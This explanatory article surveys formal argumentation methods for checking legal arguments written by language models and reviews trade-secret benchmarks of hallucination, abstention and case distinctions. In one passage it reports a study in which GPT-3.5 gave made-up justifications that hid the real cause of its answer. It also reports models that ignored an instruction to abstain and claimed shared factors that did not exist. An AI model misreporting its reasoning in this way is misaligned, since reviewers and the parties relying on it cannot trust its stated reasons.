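# Checking language model legal arguments with formal argumentation methods

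## Formal argumentation and the three faults it is asked to find

Formal argumentation is a field between logic and artificial intelligence that represents arguments as structures a computer can evaluate. A researcher writes claims, reasons and objections in a fixed notation, and a program works out which claims survive the objections. Researchers have applied it to law since the 1970s. It suits law because, as Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues observe in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, the two sides in a legal dispute present arguments and a court determines which to accept.

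Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may give this old research a new use. They write legal prose that reads well whether or not the reasoning is sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes how researchers gave several models, which are now old, the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised the style of the written answers, and GPT-4.1's text could almost have passed for a professional's, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

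A formal check would be useful if it caught three faults that good style hides: distinct doctrines treated as one, unsupported inferences, and missing objections. We need to know what the formal models compute to judge whether it could.

### Why legal conclusions are defeasible

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, but new premises can overturn a legal conclusion. The legal theorist Sartor uses criminal liability as an example in *Argumentation in AI and law*. If a prosecutor shows that the defendant committed the act with a guilty mind, the conclusion is that the defendant should be punished. If it then emerges that the defendant acted in self-defence, that conclusion must be withdrawn, although every original premise is still true.

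An inference of this kind is defeasible, meaning it holds unless a reason against it turns up. A defeater is a fact, rule or argument that, if accepted, stops the conclusion from following. Sartor finds an early sketch of the idea in a 1949 article by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, explains that law works this way because rule-makers cannot foresee everything, so the people who apply rules sometimes have to make exceptions. Presumptions and burdens of proof have a similar effect, since a court often reaches a conclusion because the other side has failed to show otherwise.

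Some researchers wanted to keep deduction and write the exceptions into the rules. They changed "if A, then C" to "if A and not B, then C", which removes the contradiction. But each new exception means rewriting every rule it affects, and the rewritten rules become less like the language of the statute and the way lawyers argue. Early legal programs used a simpler device from the programming language Prolog. In Sartor's example, a killing is murder if it was intentional and the program cannot establish a justification. If someone adds a justification to the program's information, the program no longer concludes that the killing was murder. This works, but the program gives the same output whether the killing had no justification or nobody entered one.

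### The three faults

A teenager's contract can illustrate all of them.

Doctrinal conflation means treating two distinct legal rules, tests or kinds of authority as if they were one. For example, a memo that calls a seventeen-year-old's contract void conflates void and voidable contracts. Under the general American rule, as LibreTexts' *Capacity* explains it, the contract is voidable, so it stays enforceable unless the minor chooses to withdraw.

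An unsupported inference is a step whose conclusion does not follow from the stated facts, rules and authorities. One example is the inference that the buyer, now an adult, ratified the contract because the buyer acknowledged having made it. The model jury instruction for North Carolina courts in the UNC School of Government's *Contracts* (2003) requires more than acknowledgment for ratification.

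A defeater is missing when it applies to an argument but the argument's text does not mention or answer it. A memo has this fault if it concludes that the signature binds the buyer but never mentions that the buyer was seventeen.

Conflation is often the hardest of these faults to see, because a conflated argument can be correct in every other respect. Under the same North Carolina instruction, a former minor who wants to escape a contract for land must disavow it within three years of turning eighteen. For goods, the limit is a reasonable time, which depends on the facts. The notes to the instruction cite *Bobby Floars Toyota v. Smith*, a 1980 decision which held that ten months was too long for a car because cars constantly lose value. A memo that gives the buyer of a car three years is therefore wrong, even though the rule is real and from the right state and the arithmetic is correct.

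### Arguments that attack one another

Most of the formal work rests on Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which took its guiding principle from an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best. Dung's move was to forget what arguments are made of. An argumentation framework is a pair

AF = (AR, attacks)

where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation on that set, a record of which argument attacks which. Nothing else about an argument matters.

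A set S of arguments defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. X is then called acceptable with respect to S. The function F takes a set S and returns all the arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set that F returns unchanged. In a finite framework, one can compute it by hand, starting with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that have no attackers. One adds those arguments, then any arguments they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add.

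Suppose a car dealer sues a young buyer for the price.

- Argument A: the buyer signed the contract, so the contract binds.
- Argument B: the buyer was a minor when signing and has disaffirmed the contract (declared a refusal to be bound), so it does not bind.
- Argument C: before trying to withdraw, the buyer had ratified the contract after coming of age, so the defence of infancy is gone.

Argument B, the infancy defence, attacks A. Argument C, ratification, attacks B, because ratification extinguishes the infancy defence under North Carolina law. The trial follows the same order. Under the UNC School of Government's instruction, the jury considers ratification only after it has found for the defendant on infancy, and the plaintiff must prove ratification.

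Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C attacks A's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the contract binds. Removing arguments gives the following results.

| Arguments in the framework | Attacks | Grounded extension | Does the contract bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B on A, C on B | A, C | Yes |
| A, B | B on A | B | No |
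| A | none | A | Yes |

A stands in both the first and last rows, in the first because someone answered the objection to it and in the last because nobody raised that objection. The calculation is correct both times, but the result for the last row doesn't show that an objection is missing. A reader can see from the graph that A has no attackers, but an argument may have no attackers either because it is unassailable or because no one has tried to attack it.

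The grounded extension therefore shows only which of the arguments in the framework to accept. The semantics (the rules that determine which arguments to accept) cannot supply a missing defeater. It has to come from outside the framework, such as from a lawyer, a machine-readable body of law, a second model, or a list of critical questions, which are the standard questions for testing a given type of argument.

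Moving the case to another legal system shows how much depends on that outside supply. An act of 1874 in the Irish Statute Book barred lawsuits on an adult's ratification of a debt contracted in infancy. This bar, argument D, attacks C, and for a court bound by the act the calculation runs F(∅) = {D}, then F({D}) = {B, D}. The result excludes A, so the dealer loses. The same act made minors' contracts for goods "absolutely void", apart from contracts for necessaries, so the memo that confused void with voidable might have been right there. Whether an argument conflates two doctrines or omits a defeater depends on which law applies, and someone has to give the program that information.

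### Inside an argument

Dung's arguments are dots joined by arrows. That is enough to calculate a verdict, but it leaves open where the arrows come from, and it offers no way to examine a single step of reasoning. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, set out the most widely used way of filling this in. (Carneades is a similar system built on a different logical framework.)

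In ASPIC+, an argument is a tree with premises at the bottom. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may dispute, and the rest are ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Each step up the tree applies a rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, anyone who accepts that Holland Park is in London and that John was in Holland Park must accept that John was in London. A defeasible rule creates only a presumption, as when someone infers that an event happened because a witness said so.

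The dealer's claim of ratification illustrates the three ways to attack such an argument. The dealer argues that the buyer, after turning eighteen, promised to go forward with the contract, and that making such a promise ratifies it.

An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise. The buyer never made the promise.

A rebutting attack contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step. For example, if the step concludes that the buyer ratified the deal, a rebutting attack would be that there was no ratification, because the buyer had already returned the car and told the dealer the deal was off.

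An undercutting attack is a claim that the rule does not apply, and it leaves the premise and conclusion unchallenged. Here, the buyer made the promise without knowing that the law imposed no duty to pay, and North Carolina does not count a promise made in ignorance of that. The promise is therefore no reason to think the buyer ratified, though later conduct might still amount to ratification.

Strict steps cannot be attacked in any of these ways, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step has to find fault with something lower in the argument tree.

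In the contract example, B attacks A but A does not attack B because of how the arguments are ranked. Both use defeasible rules to reach contradictory conclusions, so each could rebut the other. ASPIC+ lets the user rank arguments, and a rebuttal fails if its target ranks strictly higher. If the user ranks the infancy exception above the general rule that signatures bind, only B's attack succeeds. Without a ranking, and without C, the grounded extension is empty and neither side wins. C's attack on B doesn't depend on ranking, because C undercuts B by showing that the infancy rule no longer applies, and undercutting attacks always succeed.

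Rankings deserve some suspicion because the result can depend on a technical choice about how to compare arguments. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a university library. One argument goes from snoring to misbehaviour and from misbehaviour to exclusion, while a competing rule lets professors stay. With the same facts and rule strengths, the professor has to leave if the user compares only the last rule in each argument, but can stay if the user compares the weakest elements of each. Some researchers hold that comparing last rules suits legal reasoning better, and Sartor adopts that principle, but a lawyer reading the output would still want to know who made that choice.

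ASPIC+ excludes unsupported inference, one of the three faults, by requiring every step of an argument to apply a rule. But ordinary arguments often leave rules unstated. In Sartor's example, a police officer tells a driver to pay 100 euros for driving at 80 kilometres an hour. The officer mentions neither the speed limit nor the rule that fixes the fine, yet nobody would call the reasoning faulty. Sartor's formal account covers only arguments whose premises are all explicit, so someone has to fill the gaps before any check can run. A strict translator will flag the officer's remark as a non sequitur, while a generous one will supply whatever rule the conclusion needs and may repair a real fault without anyone noticing.

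Detecting conflation also depends on the encoding, because the formalism contains only the distinctions the encoder drew. If the rule base has separate rules for land and goods, the memo about the car fails because a car does not meet a condition of the three-year rule. If the encoder wrote a single rule about time limits, the memo passes.

A formal check also doesn't establish whether an argument's premises are correct, only whether the step from premises to conclusion is sound. Prakken (2024) drew this distinction in *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, an inaugural lecture at Utrecht University, which left the premises to lawyers as a question of legal content and treated the soundness of the step as a question for logic and argumentation theory.

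Prakken describes a practical application of ASPIC+, a tool that researchers at Utrecht built for the Dutch national police, which receives tens of thousands of complaints a year about fraud by web shops and in online auctions. The tool extracts facts from a citizen's written complaint, weighs arguments for and against fraud, and advises the citizen whether to file the complaint. For example, a product that never arrived supports a finding of fraud, while a well-known quality mark on the shop counts against it. But the tool covers a narrow subject, police experts supplied some of its rules, and it takes the citizen's facts as given because the police investigate them later.

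### Rules, cases and factors

Research on legal argument developed in two traditions. The rule-based one starts from legislation. In its best-known early work, Marek Sergot and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986. Such systems work well where there are many rules and the facts are easy to verify, as in taxes and welfare benefits, but badly where a rule contains a vague term. Prakken cites a Dutch benefits system built for a law that excused late applications if the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The designers decided that anyone up to seven days late had a reasonable excuse and anyone later did not. A computer can apply that test perfectly, but the courts, not the designers, should have decided what counts as a reasonable excuse.

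Judges tend to settle such terms by comparing cases. For example, if a claimant's own illness was a reasonable excuse in one case, a judge might have to decide whether a child's illness is one too. The case-based tradition, which began mainly in the United States with the program HYPO, models these comparisons. HYPO and its successor CATO, which was used to train law students, dealt with trade secret disputes.

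The basic unit in much of this work is the factor, a standard pattern of facts that favours one side in a type of legal dispute. In a trade secrets case, a promise of confidentiality by the defendant favours the plaintiff. A lawyer cites a precedent because it and the new case share factors that support the desired outcome. The opponent answers with a distinction, a difference between the two cases that weakens the analogy, such as a factor in the new case that favours the opponent and was absent from the precedent. In Sartor's account, the lawyer's position is strongest when the new case has every factor that supported the outcome in the precedent and no additional factor against it. The precedent then supports the same result a fortiori.

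Factors give a checker yes-or-no questions to answer, such as whether the precedent contains a factor and whether the opponent's distinction rests on a real difference. They also fit into a system of rules and attacks, since one can write a factor as a defeasible rule leading to the outcome it favours, and read a decided case as a ruling that one group of factors outweighs another. Someone must still identify the factors, and the work of encoding law by hand has kept most of these systems small.

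### What tests of language models had measured by 2024

In 2024, Prakken reviewed many researchers' experiments on whether language models can reason about law. For each experiment, Prakken asked which reasoning ability the researchers tested, against what model of reasoning, and how directly.

Some earlier studies did not test for any particular fault. Trozze, Davies and Kleinberg had ChatGPT draft complaints in cryptocurrency cases and showed them to mock jurors. The jurors found the allegations proven in 80 percent of the cases with a machine-drafted complaint, compared with 88 percent with a lawyer's. These findings measured persuasiveness, but when the same researchers asked ChatGPT which laws a set of facts might violate, it identified only about a quarter of the laws named in the real cases. In a study by Choi and colleagues, ChatGPT passed four law school exams, near the bottom of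 the class, but an exam mark mixes knowledge of the law with the ability to apply it.

Other researchers did test for a specific form of reasoning. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on tax provisions with unambiguous answers, and its accuracy ranged from 38 to 74 percent. It did worse on invented statutes full of meaningless terms, where it could not rely on knowledge from training. Servantez and colleagues reached 92.3 percent with GPT-4 by showing it how to break a rule into its elements.

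Prakken complains that where researchers made the reasoning model in these tests explicit, it was "(almost?) always" a simple deductive application of rules. Several used IRAC, the scheme of issue, rule, application and conclusion that American law schools teach to beginners. The experimenters supplied the issue, and IRAC doesn't explain how to apply a contested rule, which is most of the legal work. The tests hardly covered exceptions, competing precedents or counterarguments. Prakken notes that a conventional rule-based program would score perfectly on formalised versions of the same tasks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle an argument like the dealer's, in which the answer changes twice as objections come in.

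As a remedy, Prakken proposed using formal models of legal argument as standards for judging what language models write. The lecture outlined a method in which one converts the model's text into a formal structure, then analyses its meaning and rationality. Prakken remarked that doing this by hand is philosophy and doing it automatically is artificial intelligence again. The lecture offered no experiment to support the proposal, and Prakken conceded that nobody yet knew how to evaluate this kind of output properly.

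Judging a model's legal argument by its text alone may miss the reasons behind its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for an answer were sometimes not the ones that produced it. After seeing a run of questions whose correct answer was A, it became more likely to answer A and gave a made-up justification on the merits. Prakken accepts only in part the reply that the written justification is what matters in law, since that is what the parties and the appeal courts can assess. Where several decisions are legally acceptable, a hidden bias may still affect which one is chosen, and it may affect which arguments and evidence go into the document. A biased selection can leave out a defeater even when every step that remains is sound.

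The models in Prakken's review were GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Test design has also changed. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) tests models on factors and distinctions, and *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) builds its test from formal argument structures. Common practice has changed less. According to the survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), researchers who assess legal reasoning step by step still typically score it against rubrics that experts write by hand, and these rubrics are difficult to extend to large collections of cases.

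## Checking a generated case comparison against the facts of the cases

For trade secret disputes, checking arguments against factors takes less work than writing rubrics by hand. Once someone has recorded which factors each case contains, a program can compare a model's argument about those cases with the record. Zhang, Gray and colleagues built a pipeline that does this and described it in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*. They presented it at a workshop in June 2025, and the proceedings appeared in February 2026.

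### The three-step argument

The arguments in the test follow a pattern from HYPO, the early trade secrets program. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, designed HYPO for fields like law that may have no strong causal theory to reason from. Its arguments have three steps, or plies:

1. The plaintiff cites a precedent that the plaintiff won and points to the factors it shares with the current case.
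2. The defendant distinguishes that precedent and then cites a counterexample that the defendant won.
3. The plaintiff rebuts by distinguishing the counterexample.

HYPO assembled these steps from its own database, so it could not cite a fact that the database lacked, whereas a language model can. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) calls the older knowledge-based programs "passé" but thinks their argument schemes may still be useful as prompts, which is how the pipeline uses the three steps.

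The factors come from CATO, HYPO's successor. CATO's catalogue has 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9, and *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) prints it in full. Thirteen factors favour the plaintiff (P) and thirteen the defendant (D). Some are similar. For example, F16 applies if someone could learn the information by reverse engineering the product, while F25 applies only if the defendant actually did so. Confusing the two resembles doctrinal conflation on a smaller scale.

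Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with a current case and two precedents.

| Case | Winner | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Current case | undecided | F4 nondisclosure agreement (P), F5 agreement not specific (D), F23 waiver of confidentiality (D) |
| Plaintiff's precedent | plaintiff | F2 bribed employee (P), F4 nondisclosure agreement (P), F16 reverse-engineerable (D) |
| Defendant's precedent | defendant | F2 bribed employee (P), F5 agreement not specific (D), F12 restricted disclosures to outsiders (P) |

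In a competent argument, the plaintiff might cite a precedent in its favor because both cases have a nondisclosure agreement. The defendant answers that the precedent also involved a bribe, which the current case does not, and that the current plaintiff used an unspecific agreement and waived confidentiality. The defendant then cites a precedent in its own favor, which also had an unspecific agreement. The plaintiff replies that the current defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, which was missing from that precedent.

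### From text to score

After the model under test has written its argument, a second model, GPT-4.1, lists the factors that the argument attributes to each case. A program compares these lists with the record. For each case c, let E(c) be the set of factors the second model extracted and G(c) the set actually on record. Three counts, each summed over the three cases, go into the scores:

N = Σ |G(c)|, the number of recorded factors

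H = Σ |E(c) \ G(c)|, the number of invented factors

U = Σ |E(c) ∩ G(c)|, the number of recorded factors that the argument uses

The scores are then

hallucination accuracy = (1 − H/N) × 100%

factor utilization = (U/N) × 100%

abstention ratio = (correct abstentions / triples that call for abstention) × 100%

A factor counts once for every case that has it, so the example has nine recorded factors. Suppose a model writes that the current defendant bribed an employee. Both precedents have that factor but the current case does not, so H = 1 and accuracy is 1 − 1/9, or 88.9 percent. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the experiment when it attributed F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) to a precedent that lacked it.

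The competent argument above uses six of the nine factors: all three from the current case, F2 and F4 from the plaintiff's precedent, and F5 from the defendant's, so its utilization is 66.7 percent. A good argument can score well below 100 percent because some recorded factors may be of little use to either side.

The accuracy formula divides by the number of factors on record, not by the number of claims in the text, so an argument that makes only two factual claims about the example, one of them false, still scores 88.9 percent. This makes the percentages easy to misread. A reader would learn more from the names of the invented and omitted factors, which the same comparison produces.

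### Eight models and ninety triples

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in May 2025, all now well behind the strongest public models. A generator produced 30 triples, each made up of a current case and two precedents, in each of three modes. In the arguable mode, the current case shares factors with both precedents, and the plaintiff's precedent comes first. In the reordered mode, the defendant's precedent comes first, so the model has to check who won each precedent to choose which to cite. In the non-arguable mode, the current case shares no factors with either precedent, and the prompt told the models to write a set sentence and stop.

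| Model | Accuracy: arguable | Accuracy: reordered | Accuracy: non-arguable | Utilization: arguable | Utilization: reordered | Correct abstentions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.2% | 85.2% | 76.6% | 26 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97.0% | 98.2% | 94.4% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 7 |
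| Llama-3-70B | 96.4% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 77.5% | 74.6% | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.4% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 64.6% | 61.4% | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 63.8% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.4% | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0 |

Every model scored over 90 percent for accuracy when there was an argument to make, but scores that high can still include serious errors. The test cases had about twelve factors each, or roughly 36 per triple, so one invented factor lowers the score by less than three points. GPT-4o's 99.6 percent means about one invented factor in every eight arguments. DeepSeek's 91.4 percent means about three in each argument, which would be a serious problem in a legal brief.

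Omitted factors were much more common than invented ones. In the arguable mode, GPT-4o-mini invented about one factor per argument but left out more than half of the roughly 36 available. Leaving out a factor can mean missing an objection. In one rebuttal, for example, Llama-3-8B did not mention that the current plaintiff had restricted disclosures to outsiders and that the plaintiff in the defendant's precedent had not. The utilization score is the closest the pipeline comes to finding a missing defeater, but it counts decisive and trivial factors equally.

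### When there is nothing to argue

Five of the eight models stopped in fewer than a quarter of the non-arguable triples, and three of those five never stopped. DeepSeek's reasoning trace included the instruction to stop if there were no common factors, but the model then wrote that the current case and a precedent shared two factors.

In this mode, the precedents are designed to share no factors with the current case, so any claim of a shared factor is false and lowers the accuracy score. A baseless argument can avoid this penalty only by making no comparison. GPT-4o produced such an argument, listing invasive techniques and deception as factors in the plaintiff's favour. Both factors were on record for the current case, but neither precedent had them, so the precedents did not support the conclusion. Because every statement in the argument was true, only the abstention test could detect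 the unsupported inference.

Whether the model stops when there is no valid argument seems to depend heavily on the prompt. In a companion study from the same month, *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) gave GPT-4o 90 non-arguable triples, and it stopped in none of them. The pipeline's prompt had opened with a capitalised instruction to stop, while the companion study's prompt ended with a milder request to state clearly if a step had no valid argument. The companion study's cases also had fewer factors, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

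The companion study tried to fix the problem by adding a reviewer, a second instance of the model instructed to count the factors that the current case shared with the cited precedent and to halt the argument if there were none. With the reviewer and a further instance that polished the text, Llama-4-Maverick stopped in 79 of the 90 triples, but GPT-4o stopped in only 12. This check doesn't need a language model, because the cases were already lists of factor codes, and a few lines of ordinary code can check whether two lists have an element in common. Anyone who has such lists can run that test before asking for an argument, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model.

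Whether the model should abstain also depends on the task. In the pipeline, it should still make an argument when the first precedent went to the defendant, because it may cite either precedent. In the companion study, it should abstain when the precedent assigned to the plaintiff went to the defendant, though a practising lawyer would look for another precedent.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the pipeline on 2026 models. In the closest study, *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026), instances of GPT-5-mini played plaintiff, defendant and judge in a three-step exchange. The study scored the judge's yes-or-no answers to legal and logical questions but did not check factors. The exchange did about as well overall as asking the model once.

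Newer evidence on abstention comes from outside law. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, mostly on questions that lacked necessary information. The models abstained less reliably than people did, and the gap between answering and abstaining was wider than in versions of the same models without reasoning training. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on, much as DeepSeek did. But these models had at most 32 billion parameters, and in the trade secrets test the two reasoning models stopped more often than four of the other six, so it is unclear how the largest current models would behave.

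### The extractor and the synthetic cases

The scores depend on how accurately GPT-4.1 reads the arguments. Zhang and colleagues report that spot checks showed high accuracy, but they give no figure. If GPT-4.1 overlooks an invented factor, the accuracy score is too high, and if it assigns a factor to the wrong case, the model under test is penalized for GPT-4.1's mistake.

GPT-4.1's task was easy here because the sample argument in the prompt cites factors by code and name, and the models followed it. A real brief would say that an engineer signed a confidentiality agreement, and the extractor would have to recognise that as F4. The 2026 study of factors by Zhang and Ashley is somewhat encouraging. A human check confirmed the labels that models had assigned to 217 of 220 short passages. But another model had written the passages, each two to four sentences long and built around a single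 factor, and the researchers had already discarded those whose intended factor a second model could not confirm. They have not yet tested judicial opinions, where the parties may dispute the facts and the evidence for one factor may be spread over many pages.

They also searched three small models for the internal feature that best signalled each factor. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best signal both that reverse engineering was possible (F16) and that it had happened (F25). They leave for later work whether this leads a model to confuse the two in its writing. If a model wrote F25 in place of F16 in the pipeline's test, the program would report F25 as invented and F16 as omitted, but only if the extractor kept the two factors apart.

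GPT-4.1's extraction task was at least narrower than grading, since the model did not have to decide whether an argument was good. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, which examined GPT 5.4's reasoning about human rights cases, human graders were stricter overall than model graders. A person can also check GPT-4.1's lists against the text in a few minutes.

The cases are a more serious limitation, since a program generated them and some are hard to imagine in court. In the example, the defendant's precedent has an agreement that failed to specify what was confidential, but no nondisclosure agreement. The non-arguable mode produces even stranger cases. If the current case has twelve of the 26 factors and shares none with the precedents, each precedent's twelve factors must come from the remaining fourteen. The two precedents then share at least ten factors, even though they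 were decided for opposite sides.

In the published illustration of this mode, the plaintiff won the precedent even though all its factors favoured the defendant. The current case has two factors for the plaintiff and none against. Under the a fortiori test from Sartor's account, the precedent supports the current plaintiff very strongly, because a plaintiff with a far worse case won. The expected response is still to abstain, because the precedent shares no factor with the current case. Requiring a shared factor is sensible for drawing analogies, but whether the synthetic cases meet that requirement can have little to do with whether a lawyer would have an argument.

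### True factors in a bad analogy

Even with a perfect extractor and real cases, the pipeline would show only that the factors in an argument belong to the cases it attributes them to. "Faithfulness" in the paper's title means only this. It does not mean that the cited factors produced the model's conclusion, and *Cited but Not Consulted (2026)* warns against treating the citations in a model's legal reasoning as sufficient evidence of that.

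The check also doesn't establish that the argument uses the factors properly. The competent argument about the nondisclosure agreement left out two factors of the defendant's precedent, the bribe (F2) and the restricted disclosures (F12). The defendant could use them well by pointing out that the plaintiff in that case lost despite having both in its favour, while the current plaintiff has neither. If the plaintiff argued in the rebuttal that the precedent is different because it involved a bribe and restricted disclosures, the statement would be true but would help the defendant, because it shows that a plaintiff with those advantages still lost.

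GPT-4.1 would extract the same lists from both versions. Each version would score 100 percent for accuracy and 88.9 percent (eight out of nine) for utilization. The self-defeating rebuttal would outscore the competent argument on utilization because the competent argument used only six factors.

Two other errors would not change the scores. The formulas do not include the outcomes of the precedents, so a plaintiff's argument would not score lower for citing a case that the defendant won as if the plaintiff had won it. This matters most in the reordered mode, which is meant to test whether a model picks the right precedent. The extractor also records only the factors that an argument says are present, but a distinction between two cases depends equally on a factor being absent from one of them. If a defendant wrongly claimed that the current case had no nondisclosure agreement, the accuracy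 score would not change.

None of this would be hard to compute from the factor lists, because the catalogue records which side each factor favours. A checker would also need to know who was relying on the factor and for what purpose. Zhang and Gray wrote rules for this that a deterministic solver can apply.

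## Finding the differences that defeat an analogy with a precedent

Zhang and Gray, with Matthias Grabmair and Kevin Ashley, wrote rules for finding the differences between two cases that are serious enough to defeat an analogy. The ideas come from CATO's lessons for law students. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S legacy* (2017) that the lessons covered which differences between a case and a precedent students can use, which of those an opponent can downplay, and how. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) described the algorithms CATO used for this. Zhang and Gray restated the ideas as definitions exact enough for a program to compute the answers, then gave the same problems to language models.

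A brief that relies on a precedent makes a defeasible inference that the plaintiff should win because the plaintiff in a similar earlier case won. A defendant who distinguishes the precedent accepts it and its outcome but denies that it governs the current case, so the distinction works like an undercutting attack. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson expressed CATO's style of argument as defeasible rules with undercutting attacks, to suit ASPIC+. The plaintiff can restore the analogy by downplaying the distinction, which counts as an attack on it. Without such a reply, the analogy fails, although the plaintiff may still win on another precedent.

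A brief that omits such a distinction is therefore missing a defeater. In the contract example, someone had to think of the buyer's age, but here a program can find the defeater without help if it has the factors of both cases and a record of what each factor is evidence for.

### Factors, concerns and issues

That record is CATO's factor hierarchy. Zhang and Gray's version has the factors at the bottom, eleven legal concerns in the middle and five issues at the top, such as whether the defendant obtained the information by improper means. Each link means that one item is evidence for or against another.

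*Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) sets out CATO's links as a table. The following links matter for the example from the previous section, in which the current case has F4, F5 and F23, and the precedent, which the plaintiff won, has F2, F4 and F16.

| Factor | Concerns directly above it | Issues it reaches |
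|---|---|---|
| F2 bribed employee (P) | questionable means | improper means |
| F4 nondisclosure agreement (P) | notice of confidentiality; express agreement; efforts to keep the secret from the defendant | confidential relationship; trade secret |
| F5 agreement not specific (D) | notice of confidentiality | confidential relationship |
| F16 reverse-engineerable (D) | information available elsewhere | trade secret; improper means |
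| F23 waiver of confidentiality (D) | efforts to maintain secrecy; notice of confidentiality; express agreement | trade secret; confidential relationship |

Every link is either strong or weak, and a path through several links is strong only if all of them are. When two factors in a case favour opposite sides and lead to the same concern, a factor with a strong path blocks one with a weak path. A factor gives a concern effective support if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it.

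Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues quote an example from Vincent Aleven, who developed CATO with Ashley. If the plaintiff's product was unique on the market (F15), that is some reason to think that nobody outside the business knew the secret, unless the plaintiff had disclosed the secret in a public forum (F27).

### One distinction, step by step

Let N be the set of factors in the new case, P the set in the precedent, w the side that won the precedent, and s(f) the side that factor f favours. Then f is a distinction if

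f ∈ P, f ∉ N and s(f) = w, or

f ∈ N, f ∉ P and s(f) ≠ w.

The first line covers factors that favoured the precedent's winner and are missing from the current case, such as F2, the bribe. The second covers factors in the current case that favour the side that lost the precedent, here F5 and F23. F4 is in both cases, so it is not a distinction. F16 is only in the precedent, but it favours the defendant, who lost that case. Its absence strengthens the current plaintiff's case, so the defendant cannot use it as a distinction.

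A distinction is significant if the defendant can emphasise it and the plaintiff cannot downplay it. The plaintiff can downplay a distinction if the case that lacks it has another factor, favouring the same side, that effectively supports a concern above the distinction. The defendant can emphasise the distinction if the case that lacks it has no such support for one of those concerns. Both may be possible for the same distinction, because a factor can have several concerns above it.

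The bribe (F2) supports the concern of questionable means and, through it, the issue of improper means. The current plaintiff's only favourable factor is the nondisclosure agreement, which has no path to either. The defendant can therefore emphasise that the earlier plaintiff proved dishonest conduct and this one has not. The plaintiff has no substitute for the bribe, so F2 is significant.

That result depends on where the hierarchy stops. CATO keeps its five issues separate, but a later program called IBP joined them to predict outcomes. In IBP's model, a plaintiff can prove misappropriation by showing either improper means or both a confidential relationship and use of the information. With that extra level, the bribe and the nondisclosure agreement are both linked to misappropriation, so the plaintiff could reply that a broken promise can establish it just as a bribe can. The defendant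 would then point to the waiver, and the strength of the links would decide whether the waiver blocks that reply.

Whether F23, the waiver, is significant depends on the exact wording of the rules. It shares no concern with F16, the only factor for the defendant in the precedent, but both lead to the issue of whether the information was a trade secret. Zhang and Gray's formal definition counts only shared concerns, so the waiver is significant. Their prompts also count shared issues, so the plaintiff can reply that the earlier plaintiff had a weakness on the same issue and still won. The waiver is then not significant unless the nondisclosure agreement blocks F16 in the precedent.

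### Six models and a solver

A generator produced 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case, and a deterministic solver computed the answers. The models received the cases as factor codes instead of prose, along with the definitions, a list of steps, one solved example and, for the second and third tasks, the hierarchy as a text diagram.

The first task was to list all the distinctions, and every model got every pair right. The second was to analyse a single distinction, and the third was to list all the significant ones. The table also gives the average number of tokens (word fragments) each model used for reasoning when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

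| Model | One distinction | All significant distinctions | Tokens, one distinction (right / wrong) | Tokens, all significant (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 78.66% | 33.99% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
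| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3 (non-thinking) | 30.04% | 0.00% | – | – |

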